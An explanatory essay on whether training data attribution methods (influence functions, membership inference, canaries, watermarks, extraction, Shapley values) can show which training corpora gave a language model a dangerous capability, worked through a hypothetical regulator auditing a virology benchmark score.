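# Can training data attribution establish where a dangerous capability came from?

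## What training data attribution is, and what a capability audit would ask of it

Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each part of a training set contributed to what a machine learning model does. One might use it to ask which mislabelled emails led a spam filter to block a newsletter. One might also ask which parts of the training text contributed to an answer or skill of a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from trillions of words. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source software library for this work, defines the goal as determining the causal effect of each training item on a behaviour of interest. The methods only estimate that effect, and some of the estimates are rough.

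Much of the demand for training data attribution has come from people who want to find out why a model misbehaves, set a price for data or settle a dispute over copying. A newer idea is to use it to find where a model got an ability that could help someone do great harm, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, call the study of such links between data and abilities "capability provenance". In a capability-provenance audit, then, a developer or an outsider investigates which data gave a model a particular ability.

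### How a language model acquires an ability

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters, or weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. The training program feeds in a passage of text, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The program then computes the loss, which measures how badly these predictions fit the actual text, and the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It adjusts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

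This routine makes it hard for an auditor to trace an ability to particular documents. A document affects the model only through the small steps it helps to cause. Each step averages over many documents, and later steps build on earlier ones or undo them. The finished parameters don't record which documents shaped them. Developers do save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints. A researcher can use a series of checkpoints to see when an ability appeared, if the developer kept them and is willing to share them.

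The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, and at this point they can remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training adapts the base model for use. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as worked answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, people or an automatic checker reward the good ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

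For most commercial models, the public knows little beyond this outline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The researchers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources and academic papers converted from PDF. They then used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents. Three more stages followed: fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The researchers also deliberately included instruction data in the middle of the base model's training, so the line between absorbing text and learning to answer questions is less clear than the names of the stages suggest.

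An ability can enter at any of these points. A model probably learns facts about a family of viruses in pretraining, while fine-tuning may only teach it to recall them in an exam. Checkpoints help distinguish these cases. *Olmo 3* comes with checkpoints from every stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used such releases from two developers to track how models changed at each stage of post-training. An auditor could run the same test on each checkpoint to find the stage where the score rose, but that stage may still contain trillions of tokens.

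Two kinds of training make a capability's source harder to trace. In reinforcement learning, the model learns largely from text it has generated itself, so there may be no outside document behind a given improvement. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. An auditor who traced the student's ability to those examples would then have to investigate the training data of the teacher, which may belong to another company.

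### Dangerous capabilities and the tests that stand in for them

Developers and governments define a dangerous capability by what a person could do with the model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers systems that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers models that meaningfully help novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI (2026) has since confirmed that the framework is still the foundation of its approach.

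Governments define dangerous capabilities in a similar way. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One of the routes the law lists is expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Weapons of these four types are among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could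 not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

Evaluators can't test a model for a dangerous capability as directly as they test its arithmetic. A faithful test would have someone try to build the weapon, and even a written exam would have to contain the knowledge that evaluators want to keep from spreading. For biology, *ABC-Bench* (2026) therefore sets the rule of testing abilities that could empower an attacker while revealing as little hazardous information as possible. Evaluators instead use a proxy benchmark, a test of harmless knowledge that they think goes with the dangerous ability. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity about what they call the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and the developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

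This caution leaves a gap between a model's score and the danger it poses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports one model's results on the chemistry questions, warns that a difference in scores does not directly establish a difference in practical capacity for misuse. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a scale with knowledge tests at the far end, applied research tasks in the middle, and uplift studies at the near end, in which researchers measure whether people do better at real tasks with a model's help than without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports different results at the two ends: models help a great deal with information, but their measured help with the full sequence of steps to a weapon remains low and uncertain. A score can also be high because the test questions leaked into the training data.

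All of this applies to attribution, because every attribution method needs a query, which is the behaviour to be explained, expressed as a number. For a weapons-related ability, that number will usually be the model's error on a set of proxy questions. An audit could then directly show, at most, that some body of text improved performance on those questions. Separate evidence would be needed to show that this improvement helps anyone build a weapon.

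### From regression to language models

Statisticians were working on the question behind attribution long before language models existed. A single odd observation can pull a fitted line towards itself. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) traces the usual way of handling this to R. Dennis Cook, who in 1977 introduced what is now called Cook's distance, a measure of how much one data point influences a regression. Statisticians working on robust methods, which are meant to withstand bad data, developed the related idea of an influence function, which measures how far a result moves if one observation counts for slightly more.

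Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions to modern machine learning. They wanted to know how a model's prediction would change if a given training example had been absent. Retraining once per example was far too slow, so they calculated the effect of giving the example slightly more weight and extrapolated to removing it. On a simple model that recognises handwritten digits, they removed examples one at a time and retrained, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. They used the method mainly to understand and debug models, for instance by finding errors in a dataset. They also showed that an attacker could use the same calculation to make almost invisible changes to training images that flip a model's later predictions.

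The next use of attribution was to price data. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed Data Shapley, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It credits each item with its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the data could be added. The rule is attractive for paying contributors but impractical to compute exactly. As Quirke and colleagues point out, it needs a retraining run for every possible subset of the data, which comes to about a million billion runs for 50 documents. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a collection of fiction may be worth less to a developer who already has another one. More computing power would not remove this difficulty, because what a corpus (a named body of training data) adds depends on the other data used, whether it contains novels or laboratory protocols.

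The remaining use is in copyright, where writers and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work and whether a particular answer draws on it. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks candidate source documents for a given output, lists copyright and provenance analysis among its intended benefits.

Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, and the field has grown quickly since. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts, and none did best on all three. Researchers have begun to use attribution on weapons-related knowledge, on a small scale. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 130 million tokens and traced its score on a biosecurity proxy back to individual tokens. The pretraining run for *Olmo 3* used about 45,000 times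 as many tokens.

### A regulator with three corpora

Suppose that a regulator tests a new language model on a virology proxy benchmark and finds that it answers 80 percent of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would yield 25. The figure is invented but ordinary; the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 78 to 86 percent for four models on a comparable biology test. The developer's records list three corpora that might matter: open-access journals, a general web crawl, and a collection of laboratory protocols that the developer licensed from a publisher. Suspicion falls on the protocols. There are at least five things the regulator might want to claim:

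1. The collection was in the training data.
2. The model repeats the collection.
3. The collection contributed to the ability.
4. Without the collection, the model would lack the ability.
5. Someone is responsible for the model's having the ability.

In conversation these run together easily. They need different evidence, and proof of one can leave the next wide open.

Whether the collection was in the training data is a question of membership. Purchase records and training logs could settle it, and sometimes tests on the model could too. But membership doesn't establish what effect the collection had, since the model may have learned nothing from the protocols that it hadn't already learned from the journals.

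To show that the model repeats the collection, the regulator would compare the model's outputs with the collection's documents. A match shows textual support, but doesn't establish where the model learned the text. If the protocol and a journal article share a paragraph, the model could have picked it up from either. Text can also shape an answer without containing it, so a missing match doesn't rule out influence. Matlin and colleagues distinguish identifying what shaped a behaviour from finding sources that support an output, and they cite work on fact tracing in which influential examples supported an answer without stating the fact. *DataDignity* similarly warns that a high rank in its own results is evidence that a document supports the output, not proof that it caused the output.

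Contribution is the claim that attribution methods address directly. Testing it requires comparing the existing model with one trained without the collection, or with less of it. The regulator could order that second model built. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, which a government could afford once or twice, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions. An estimate that needs no full retraining is therefore appealing, but the regulator would need to know how far to trust it.

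The claim that the model would lack the ability without the collection is much stronger than the claim that the collection contributed to it, but people often infer the first from the second. If removing the protocols lowered the score from 80 percent to 74, the protocols contributed, but the model would still retain much of its virology knowledge. The journals and the protocols may also contain the same information. Removing either one would then barely change the score, while removing both would lower it sharply, so a regulator who tested one corpus at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

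Some of these claims imply others. If the model would lack the ability without the collection, then the collection contributed to it, and if the collection contributed, it was presumably in the model's training data. That last inference can fail, because a student model's ability can come partly from protocols that only its teacher trained on.

No measurement of the model can establish responsibility, which depends on who chose the data, what they knew, and what duty they were under. A publisher that licensed its protocols in good faith might have contributed more to the score than anyone else and still not be to blame. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages of training, so the firm that bought the collection may not be the firm that released the model. A legal case may also depend on facts that attribution does not measure. California's definition of catastrophic risk,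 for example, excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. If the open-access journals print much the same protocols, that exclusion could matter more to the regulator's case than any estimate of what the licensed collection contributed.

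## Proving that a text was in the training data or was copied

Copyright disputes center on the first two claims on the regulator's list, that the collection was in the training data and that the model repeats it. A writer who sues a developer, as Richard Kadrey and others did in *Kadrey v. Meta*, can try to prove either claim without showing that the book made the model better at anything. Researchers have worked extensively on ways to prove these claims without the developer's records. A regulator who can demand the records needs such methods less, unless the developer kept poor records or is out of the regulator's reach.

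### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Training on a passage lowers the model's loss on that passage, so an investigator measures the loss on the suspect text. Because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them, the investigator then corrects for difficulty, for instance by subtracting the loss of a reference model that didn't train on the text. If the corrected loss falls below a chosen threshold, the investigator classifies the text as training data. This calculation needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a substitute that uses only the model's written output. The investigator supplies the opening of the text, collects many continuations and measures how closely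 they resemble the real one.

The investigator must then work out the false positive rate, which is the chance that the test flags a text the model never trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that nobody can do this for a large commercial model. To define the rate, they imagine that a developer who has collected the text flips a coin to decide whether to keep it in the training data. The false positive rate is the share of models trained without the text for which the test would still flag it, so measuring it requires many such models. Outsiders lack the data and the training recipe to make them, and training a large model repeatedly would be prohibitively expensive even for someone who had both.

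Researchers have tried to estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on texts published after the developer collected its data. Zhang and colleagues object that the false positive rate for a text is how often the test would flag it across models trained without it, which can't be measured by running one model on other texts. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain article happened to predict it well enough to be flagged. The false positive rate for that article would be 50 percent, yet a check on other articles could put it at zero. Newer texts also mention newer events, so a model may predict them less well for that reason, rather than because they weren't in its training data. Taking texts from just before and just after the cutoff date removes much of that difference. But then the test covers only texts of that age, and the developer may have copied the publisher's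 website a year before they appeared.

Another proposal tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about him. Some real evidence has the same problem. Authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, but a model might be able to do that after training only on the books' Wikipedia pages. A well-known laboratory protocol would raise the same doubt, since journals cite it and scientists discuss it online.

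Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined a trial in which an auditor presents records that the test has flagged as training data. The accused developer responds with similar records that were not used in training but that the test also flags. Rezaei and Liu found that false positive rates on such records were up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. They concluded that the tests can show that a model has memorised some group of similar records, but can't reliably identify which of them it trained on.

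Some later work claims to have solved the problem. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test a whole set of documents at once and prove a limit on the share of wrongly flagged ones. They calibrate the test on data the model is known not to have trained on. The limit holds only if this data resembles the suspect data in everything except whether the model trained on it, and Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can rarely meet that condition.

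### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of proof. The simplest is a canary, a random string that the owner plants in a text before publishing it. For example, the publisher of the protocols could draw one number at random from a list of 1,000, hide it in each protocol's web page, and later measure how well the model predicts each number on the list. If the model never trained on the pages, the true number is no more likely than any other to rank in the top ten, so the chance that it does is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. In general, if the test is positive when the true string ranks among the best *k* of *N* candidates, its false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The test requires no retraining because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw.

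The calculation assumes that the string carries no information, so nobody would quote it elsewhere. A developer who strips hidden text from web pages would also remove the canary. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that influence the topics a model brings up. Even after full paraphrasing, the test separated models that had trained on the text from models that hadn't, with an AUC above 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) These canaries survive paraphrasing because they carry some meaning, but that makes it less safe to assume that nobody else will repeat them.

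A watermark spreads the random signal through the wording. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary at each point into "green" and "red" words, and a language model rewrites the text with a preference for green ones. About half the words in ordinary text are green, so 65 green words out of 100 would occur by chance about one time in a thousand (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*). To test a suspect model, the investigator feeds it the watermarked text and counts how often the model's guess at the next word is green.

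A poorly designed watermark can cause the test to flag a model that never trained on the text. Fernandez and colleagues tried a scheme that generates several rewordings and keeps the one that happens to have the most green words. A model that had never trained on the text but had similar language habits favoured the same words, and the test gave a one-in-a-million chance of this happening by coincidence. They also found code hard to watermark, because few rewordings leave a program working. When they used the largest model they tried to rewrite the code, the test detected almost none of it. Laboratory protocols may have the same problem, since changing a quantity can ruin the procedure.

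Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make smaller edits. They choose 250 secret pairs of words at random and adjust the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They have the suspect model write 20,000 short passages and check whether the secret pairs occur together more than other pairs do. If the model's output is independent of the secret choice, the limit on false positives holds however the developer built the model. The test detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5 percent level. All of those runs involved fine-tuning on small sets of exam questions. In pretraining, a licensed collection would be a far smaller share of the training data.

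Both methods work only if the owner prepares before publishing. The shuffled order of a developer's training data is another source of randomness. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows how a developer with a record of that order can test whether another company's model derives from its own, again with an exact false positive rate.

Extraction works on old texts. The investigator gives the model a short prompt and gets back a long passage of the original, word for word. Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is therefore no evidence of copying, but a model is very unlikely to produce two sentences of a particular news report by luck. Plaintiffs have usually brought this kind of evidence. *Extracting books from production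 language models* (2026) reports recovering almost the entire text of two in-copyright books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of four commercial models tested. Most of the paper's experiments on in-copyright books recovered 10 percent or less, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that a book was absent from the training data.

Even a successful extraction doesn't identify the document that the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40 percent of them. Near-copies and shorter overlapping fragments explained many of these cases, and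 some passages were simply predictable. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1 percent. The researchers also built training sets that taught a model to complete a passage that the sets did not contain by any ordinary definition.

### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

The comparison that Zhang and colleagues call impossible can be made for one small model. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2, a model family that preceded Olmo 3, with its training data, the order of that data and its checkpoints. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used these to repeat the last 50 billion tokens of the base training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.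 They matched the documents in each pair by type of source, approximate length and how hard they were for the model to predict. They then picked one document from each pair at random and put it into the training data in place of some of the original text. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the data, so the institute's released model shows the result of the same training without the insertions.

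The main test used 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted into the training data once and the other held out. Training raised the probability that the model gave to each token of an inserted document by about 2 percent relative to its partner. The inserted document showed the larger gain in 85 percent of pairs, so training on a document once does leave a trace, but the trace was weak evidence about any single document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the held-out documents, the basic test caught 3.8 percent of the inserted ones, and a version that allowed for noise in each document's score caught 8.8 percent. These figures assume an ideal reference model, which no real investigator has. Methods with no reference model did little better than chance. If only one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than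 99 of every 100 documents flagged by the basic test would not have been in it.

Short posts were much easier to identify than long documents. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the basic test caught 52 percent of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5 percent of the full arXiv papers. The average effect per token was similar for both, but scores varied more from paper to paper, which hid the effect. Part of that variation may come from the experiment's design, because papers made up 90 percent of the inserted text. Many laboratory protocols are short and formulaic, so they might behave more like the posts.

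The effect of inserting a paper grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, the most tested. The test caught 6 percent of papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent at four copies and 79 percent at eight. The higher figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. A widely copied protocol would therefore be easier to detect than an obscure one, but its many copies would make it harder to show that the model learned it from the publisher's collection.

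After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, 89 percent of the average effect remained. Individual documents became harder to identify, though. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the AUC for ordinary arXiv papers barely changed. Much of the forgetting happened before post-training, as documents inserted near the start of the earlier stage had lost at least 79 percent of their initial effect by the end of that stage.

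Evidence about a whole collection was far stronger. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the insertions at the usual 5 percent significance level. With an ordinary published checkpoint as the reference model, the test needed 87 pairs. A publisher with thousands of protocols could still supply that many if it also had thousands of comparable unused ones. Without a proper comparison group, more data doesn't help. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been used in training, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

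Adding other papers to the training data also made papers that neither model had trained on more predictable. This gain was nearly twice the extra gain from adding the paper itself, because the model was learning something about scientific papers in general. A model could similarly become familiar with virology protocols from documents that nobody in the dispute has mentioned. The experiment covers one small model at one stage of its training, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

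### Matching an answer to documents

Textual support starts from the other end, with something the model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches the whole training set of an OLMo model, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, for passages that match an answer. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
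2. Keep the stretches made of the rarest combinations of words, so that stock phrases drop out.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge matches that overlap.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer as a whole.

The tool is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the tool looks up where that piece would fall in the list, because the longest match is always one of the two entries on either side. On a single machine with 40 terabytes of storage, tracing an answer of about 450 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

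In one example from *OLMoTrace*, a model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of its working, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The match is a useful lead, but a model that had learned to do such sums from other examples would write the same line. *OLMoTrace* warns users not to treat the documents the tool finds as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that the answer is right. A matching phrase may come from a page that goes on to say the phrase is false.

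Exact matching also misses sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did badly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, and the remaining fragments occur in many programs, so the true source no longer ranks first. Exact matching might similarly miss the source of a protocol that lists its reagents under other names.

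Looking for shared meaning avoids this, but it makes it easier to mistake a text that supports a claim for one that contributed to the model's output. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an attribution method, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The benchmark it uses, however, scores methods on finding texts that express the same fact. A method could therefore score well by retrieving relevant texts, as a search engine does, without identifying which ones caused the model to state the fact.

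For *DataDignity*, researchers at Microsoft wanted a test in which they knew the source of each answer, so they had language models write 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine open models further on those articles and on reworded versions of them, asked each model five short questions per article, and tried to trace the answers back to the articles. To catch methods that only recognise a topic, they added "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions.

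The best method in the study was a ranking program trained on examples that showed which articles were connected to which answers. On plain questions, it placed a correct source among its first ten suggestions 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for the best ordinary search method. On indirect questions about the same facts, the figures were 17.7 and 12.0 percent. A virology benchmark is probably closer to the indirect questions, since many of its items require the model to apply knowledge rather than repeat it. A regulator would also struggle to train such a program because it would have no set of virology answers with known sources.

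In its scoring, *DataDignity* counts a reworded version of an article as a correct source, and the models had trained on those versions too. A correct suggestion therefore doesn't show which version the model learned the fact from, and the regulator would have the same problem with the journals and the protocols. The paper describes the system as an aid for human reviewers and warns against using it to assign legal or causal responsibility.

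### What each success would tell the regulator

Suppose the publisher had planted canaries in its protocols and the model ranked them first. The regulator could then be nearly certain that the developer trained on the publisher's pages, or on copies that kept the hidden strings. It would still know nothing about where the virology score came from. Canaries give the strongest proof of membership, but a good canary teaches the model nothing, so it could not have contributed to any ability.

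A membership test that compared the whole collection of protocols with similar ones left out of training would come a little closer to establishing where the capability came from. It would show that training on the collection made the model better at predicting those protocols. The regulator would still have to find out whether it also changed the model's error on the benchmark questions, which are different text.

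If the model recites a protocol when the regulator asks for it, other people could get it the same way. That matters wherever the protocol came from, and if the protocol is dangerous, it might be reason enough to act. But a model that can recite a procedure may still be unable to help when the procedure goes wrong, and a model can answer questions about viruses without reciting any text.

A tracing tool might rank licensed protocols first for hundreds of the benchmark answers. The regulator could then read those protocols and check whether they contain what the model would need for those answers. But if a journal article with the same facts ranked second each time, the regulator could not tell from the ranking how far the score would fall if the developer removed the protocols and kept the articles.

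## What it means for data to have contributed to a capability

Saying that data contributed to a capability means comparing the existing model with one trained without that data, or with less of it. The claim is incomplete until someone specifies the other model, and there is usually more than one reasonable choice.

### Removing, reweighting and replacing

Let *v*(*D*) be the average virology benchmark score of models trained on dataset *D* with a fixed recipe. It is an average because two training runs on the same data can start from different random parameters or process the text in a different order, so they end with slightly different scores.

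Matlin and colleagues separate three changes that a person could make to the data, each with its own formula. Here a positive number means that the data (or the new mixture) raises the score:

- Removing a collection *Z*: *v*(*D*) − *v*(*D* without *Z*).
- Reweighting *Z* slightly: the derivative d*v*/dε at ε = 0, where each document in *Z* counts 1 + ε times as much in training as it did before.
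- Replacing the mixture: *v*(*w*′) − *v*(*w*), where *w* lists the share of training text that comes from each corpus and *w*′ is a different list.

A researcher can estimate the effect of reweighting from a single trained model, but the estimate is a slope, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Suppose the score follows the curve 30 + 50(1 − e^(−5*x*)), where *x* = 1 stands for all the virology text the developer used and *x* = 0 for none of it. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, as it would if the later documents mostly repeated the earlier ones. At *x* = 1 the slope is about 1.7, so a researcher extrapolating from it would expect the score to drop by about 1.7 points if the developer removed all the text. The actual drop is almost 50 points. Koh and Liang extrapolated in the same way, but a single image is such a small part of a dataset that the slope could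 change very little. A regulator asking about a whole corpus can't assume that the slope will stay nearly constant.

Measuring a contribution by removal also means choosing what, if anything, replaces the removed data. Suppose a model scores 80 when its training data includes the protocols. Without them, it might score 74 if the developer simply trains on less text, 79 if more journal articles fill the gap, and 73 if football reports do. The protocols contributed six points, one point or seven, and each figure is right for its own comparison. Most real experiments involve a replacement. Banaei and colleagues, for instance, replaced other text with their test documents, so strictly they measured the effect of a swap.

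A document's usefulness also depends on how long the developer trains the model, so one that doesn't help in a short run can help in a long one. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on a limited supply of web text. Models trained on carefully filtered text did better at first, but after that text had been repeated too many times, models trained on unfiltered text overtook them.

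A text's position in the training run can also affect how much it contributes. Text that helped a model form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it, while other text becomes useful only after the model has picked up the basics. Matlin and colleagues conclude that an estimate for one kind of change does not support a conclusion about another. They also warn against assuming that the examples that mattered most in the past are the ones to train on next. The same ranking may therefore not serve both an auditor tracing where a capability came from and a developer choosing new training data.

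The formulas also give an average over the models a training recipe tends to produce, but the regulator is investigating one particular model. If models trained without the protocols score anywhere from 70 to 78, the regulator can have a good estimate of the average drop in score and still be uncertain by several points about the drop for this model.

### Dividing the credit

The performance lost by removing each item of data separately need not add up to what the items achieved together, which is a problem for anyone who wants to pay for data. The Data Shapley value avoids this problem by using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953.

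Imagine that the corpora join the training set one at a time, each earning the rise in score at the moment it joins. With two corpora there are only two orders, and averaging over them gives A a value of

φ(A) = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)].

Each step in these orders represents a separate model, trained from scratch on all the data added up to that point. The orders are unrelated to the sequence in which a model reads its training text.

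Shapley proved that his is the only rule with four properties, or axioms, that people tend to accept as fair:

- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Two items that have the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- An item that never changes the score, whatever else is present, gets nothing.
- If the total is the sum of two scores, each item's share is the sum of its shares for the two.

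The Shapley axioms appealed to people who price data because they divide a buyer's fixed budget completely, pay sellers of equivalent data equally, and pay nothing for useless data. They also let a buyer who cares about both chemistry and biology calculate payments for each and add them together. But the axioms don't determine how to score the data's usefulness. Somebody has to choose the test, and a corpus that is valuable for answering exam questions may be useless for writing poetry.

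Some proposed royalty schemes measure contribution separately for each piece of output. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, proposes scoring models trained on different combinations of the owners' works by the log probability they assign to a given output. Each owner's share of the royalties is their Shapley value, calculated from these scores, divided by the total for all owners. An owner whose work made the output much more likely earns more from it, even if the output copies nothing.

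The exact calculation is feasible for a handful of corpora. The regulator's three corpora give eight combinations, and the existing model was already trained on one of them. Training a model on each of the other seven would cost about $19 million at Olmo 3's price of about $2.75 million a run, without any repeat runs to average out chance. The same calculation would cost billions of dollars for a leading commercial system, so most work on attribution goes into approximations.

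### Corpora that overlap and corpora that need each other

Even if we train a model on every combination of corpora and know every score, it can be unclear where an ability came from. Two invented cases show why. In both, the model scores 30 when trained on neither corpus and 80 when trained on both.

Corpora A and B overlap. They might be two archives with mostly the same virology papers, so either one is enough to bring the score to 80. Corpora C and D depend on each other. C might explain the basic terms needed to understand D, and D might contain the facts needed to answer the questions. C or D alone brings the score only to 35.

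| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither corpus | 30 | 30 |
| Score with either one alone | 80 | 35 |
| Score with both | 80 | 80 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 45 |
| The two separate losses, added | 0 | 90 |
| Loss from removing both | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of each | 25 | 25 |

With A and B, removing either archive alone changes nothing, so each owner could truthfully tell the regulator that the model would be just as capable without their archive. Yet removing both lowers the score by 50 points. With C and D, removing either archive lowers the score by 45 points, so each owner is, in a sense, to blame for nearly all of the ability, and the two losses add up to 90 points although the model had only 50 to lose.

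The Shapley value is 25 in every case. If A is added first, it gets 50 points and B gets none; if B is added first, the reverse holds, so each averages 25. C gets 5 points if it is added first and 45 if it is added second, which also averages 25.

That seems a reasonable way to split a payment, but it leaves out what a regulator would most want to know about where the ability came from. Someone who wants the model to lose the ability must remove both A and B, but needs to remove only one of C and D. Shapley values don't show this difference, because all four corpora get 25 points. The interaction does show it. It is the score with both corpora, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. For A and B this is 80 − 80 − 80 + 30 = −50, and for C and D it is 80 − 35 − 35 + 30 = 40. A negative interaction means that the corpora are redundant, and a positive one means that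 they are complementary.

Both cases are plausible. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found something close to the A and B case when they deleted passages and retrained their models, which could still complete many of those passages because of near-copies. And if fine-tuning only teaches a model to recall virology that it learned in pretraining, the two sets of data are complementary. A removal test on the fine-tuning examples could then attribute most of the ability to them, even though its content came from pretraining.

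I don't think a better formula could give "came from" a single correct meaning here. The four scores fully describe how the score depends on the two corpora. A single number per corpus must leave out some of that information, and which number is best depends on whether the regulator wants to pay someone, blame someone or change the model.

Redundancy also gives sellers a way to cheat. Suppose the owner of A registers a second copy of the archive under another name. There are now three interchangeable corpora, each with a Shapley value of about 16.7. The owner of A collects 33.3, and the owner of B drops from 25 to 16.7. *A Marketplace for Data* (Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar, 2019) addresses this problem. It proposes a market where buyers bid for improvements in the accuracy of a prediction, and sellers divide the proceeds by an approximate Shapley value. To make copying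 unprofitable, the market reduces the payment for data that resembles other data on sale. This also reduces payments to honest sellers whose data happens to be similar. The payments no longer add up to the whole gain, so the design loses one of the properties that made the Shapley value attractive.

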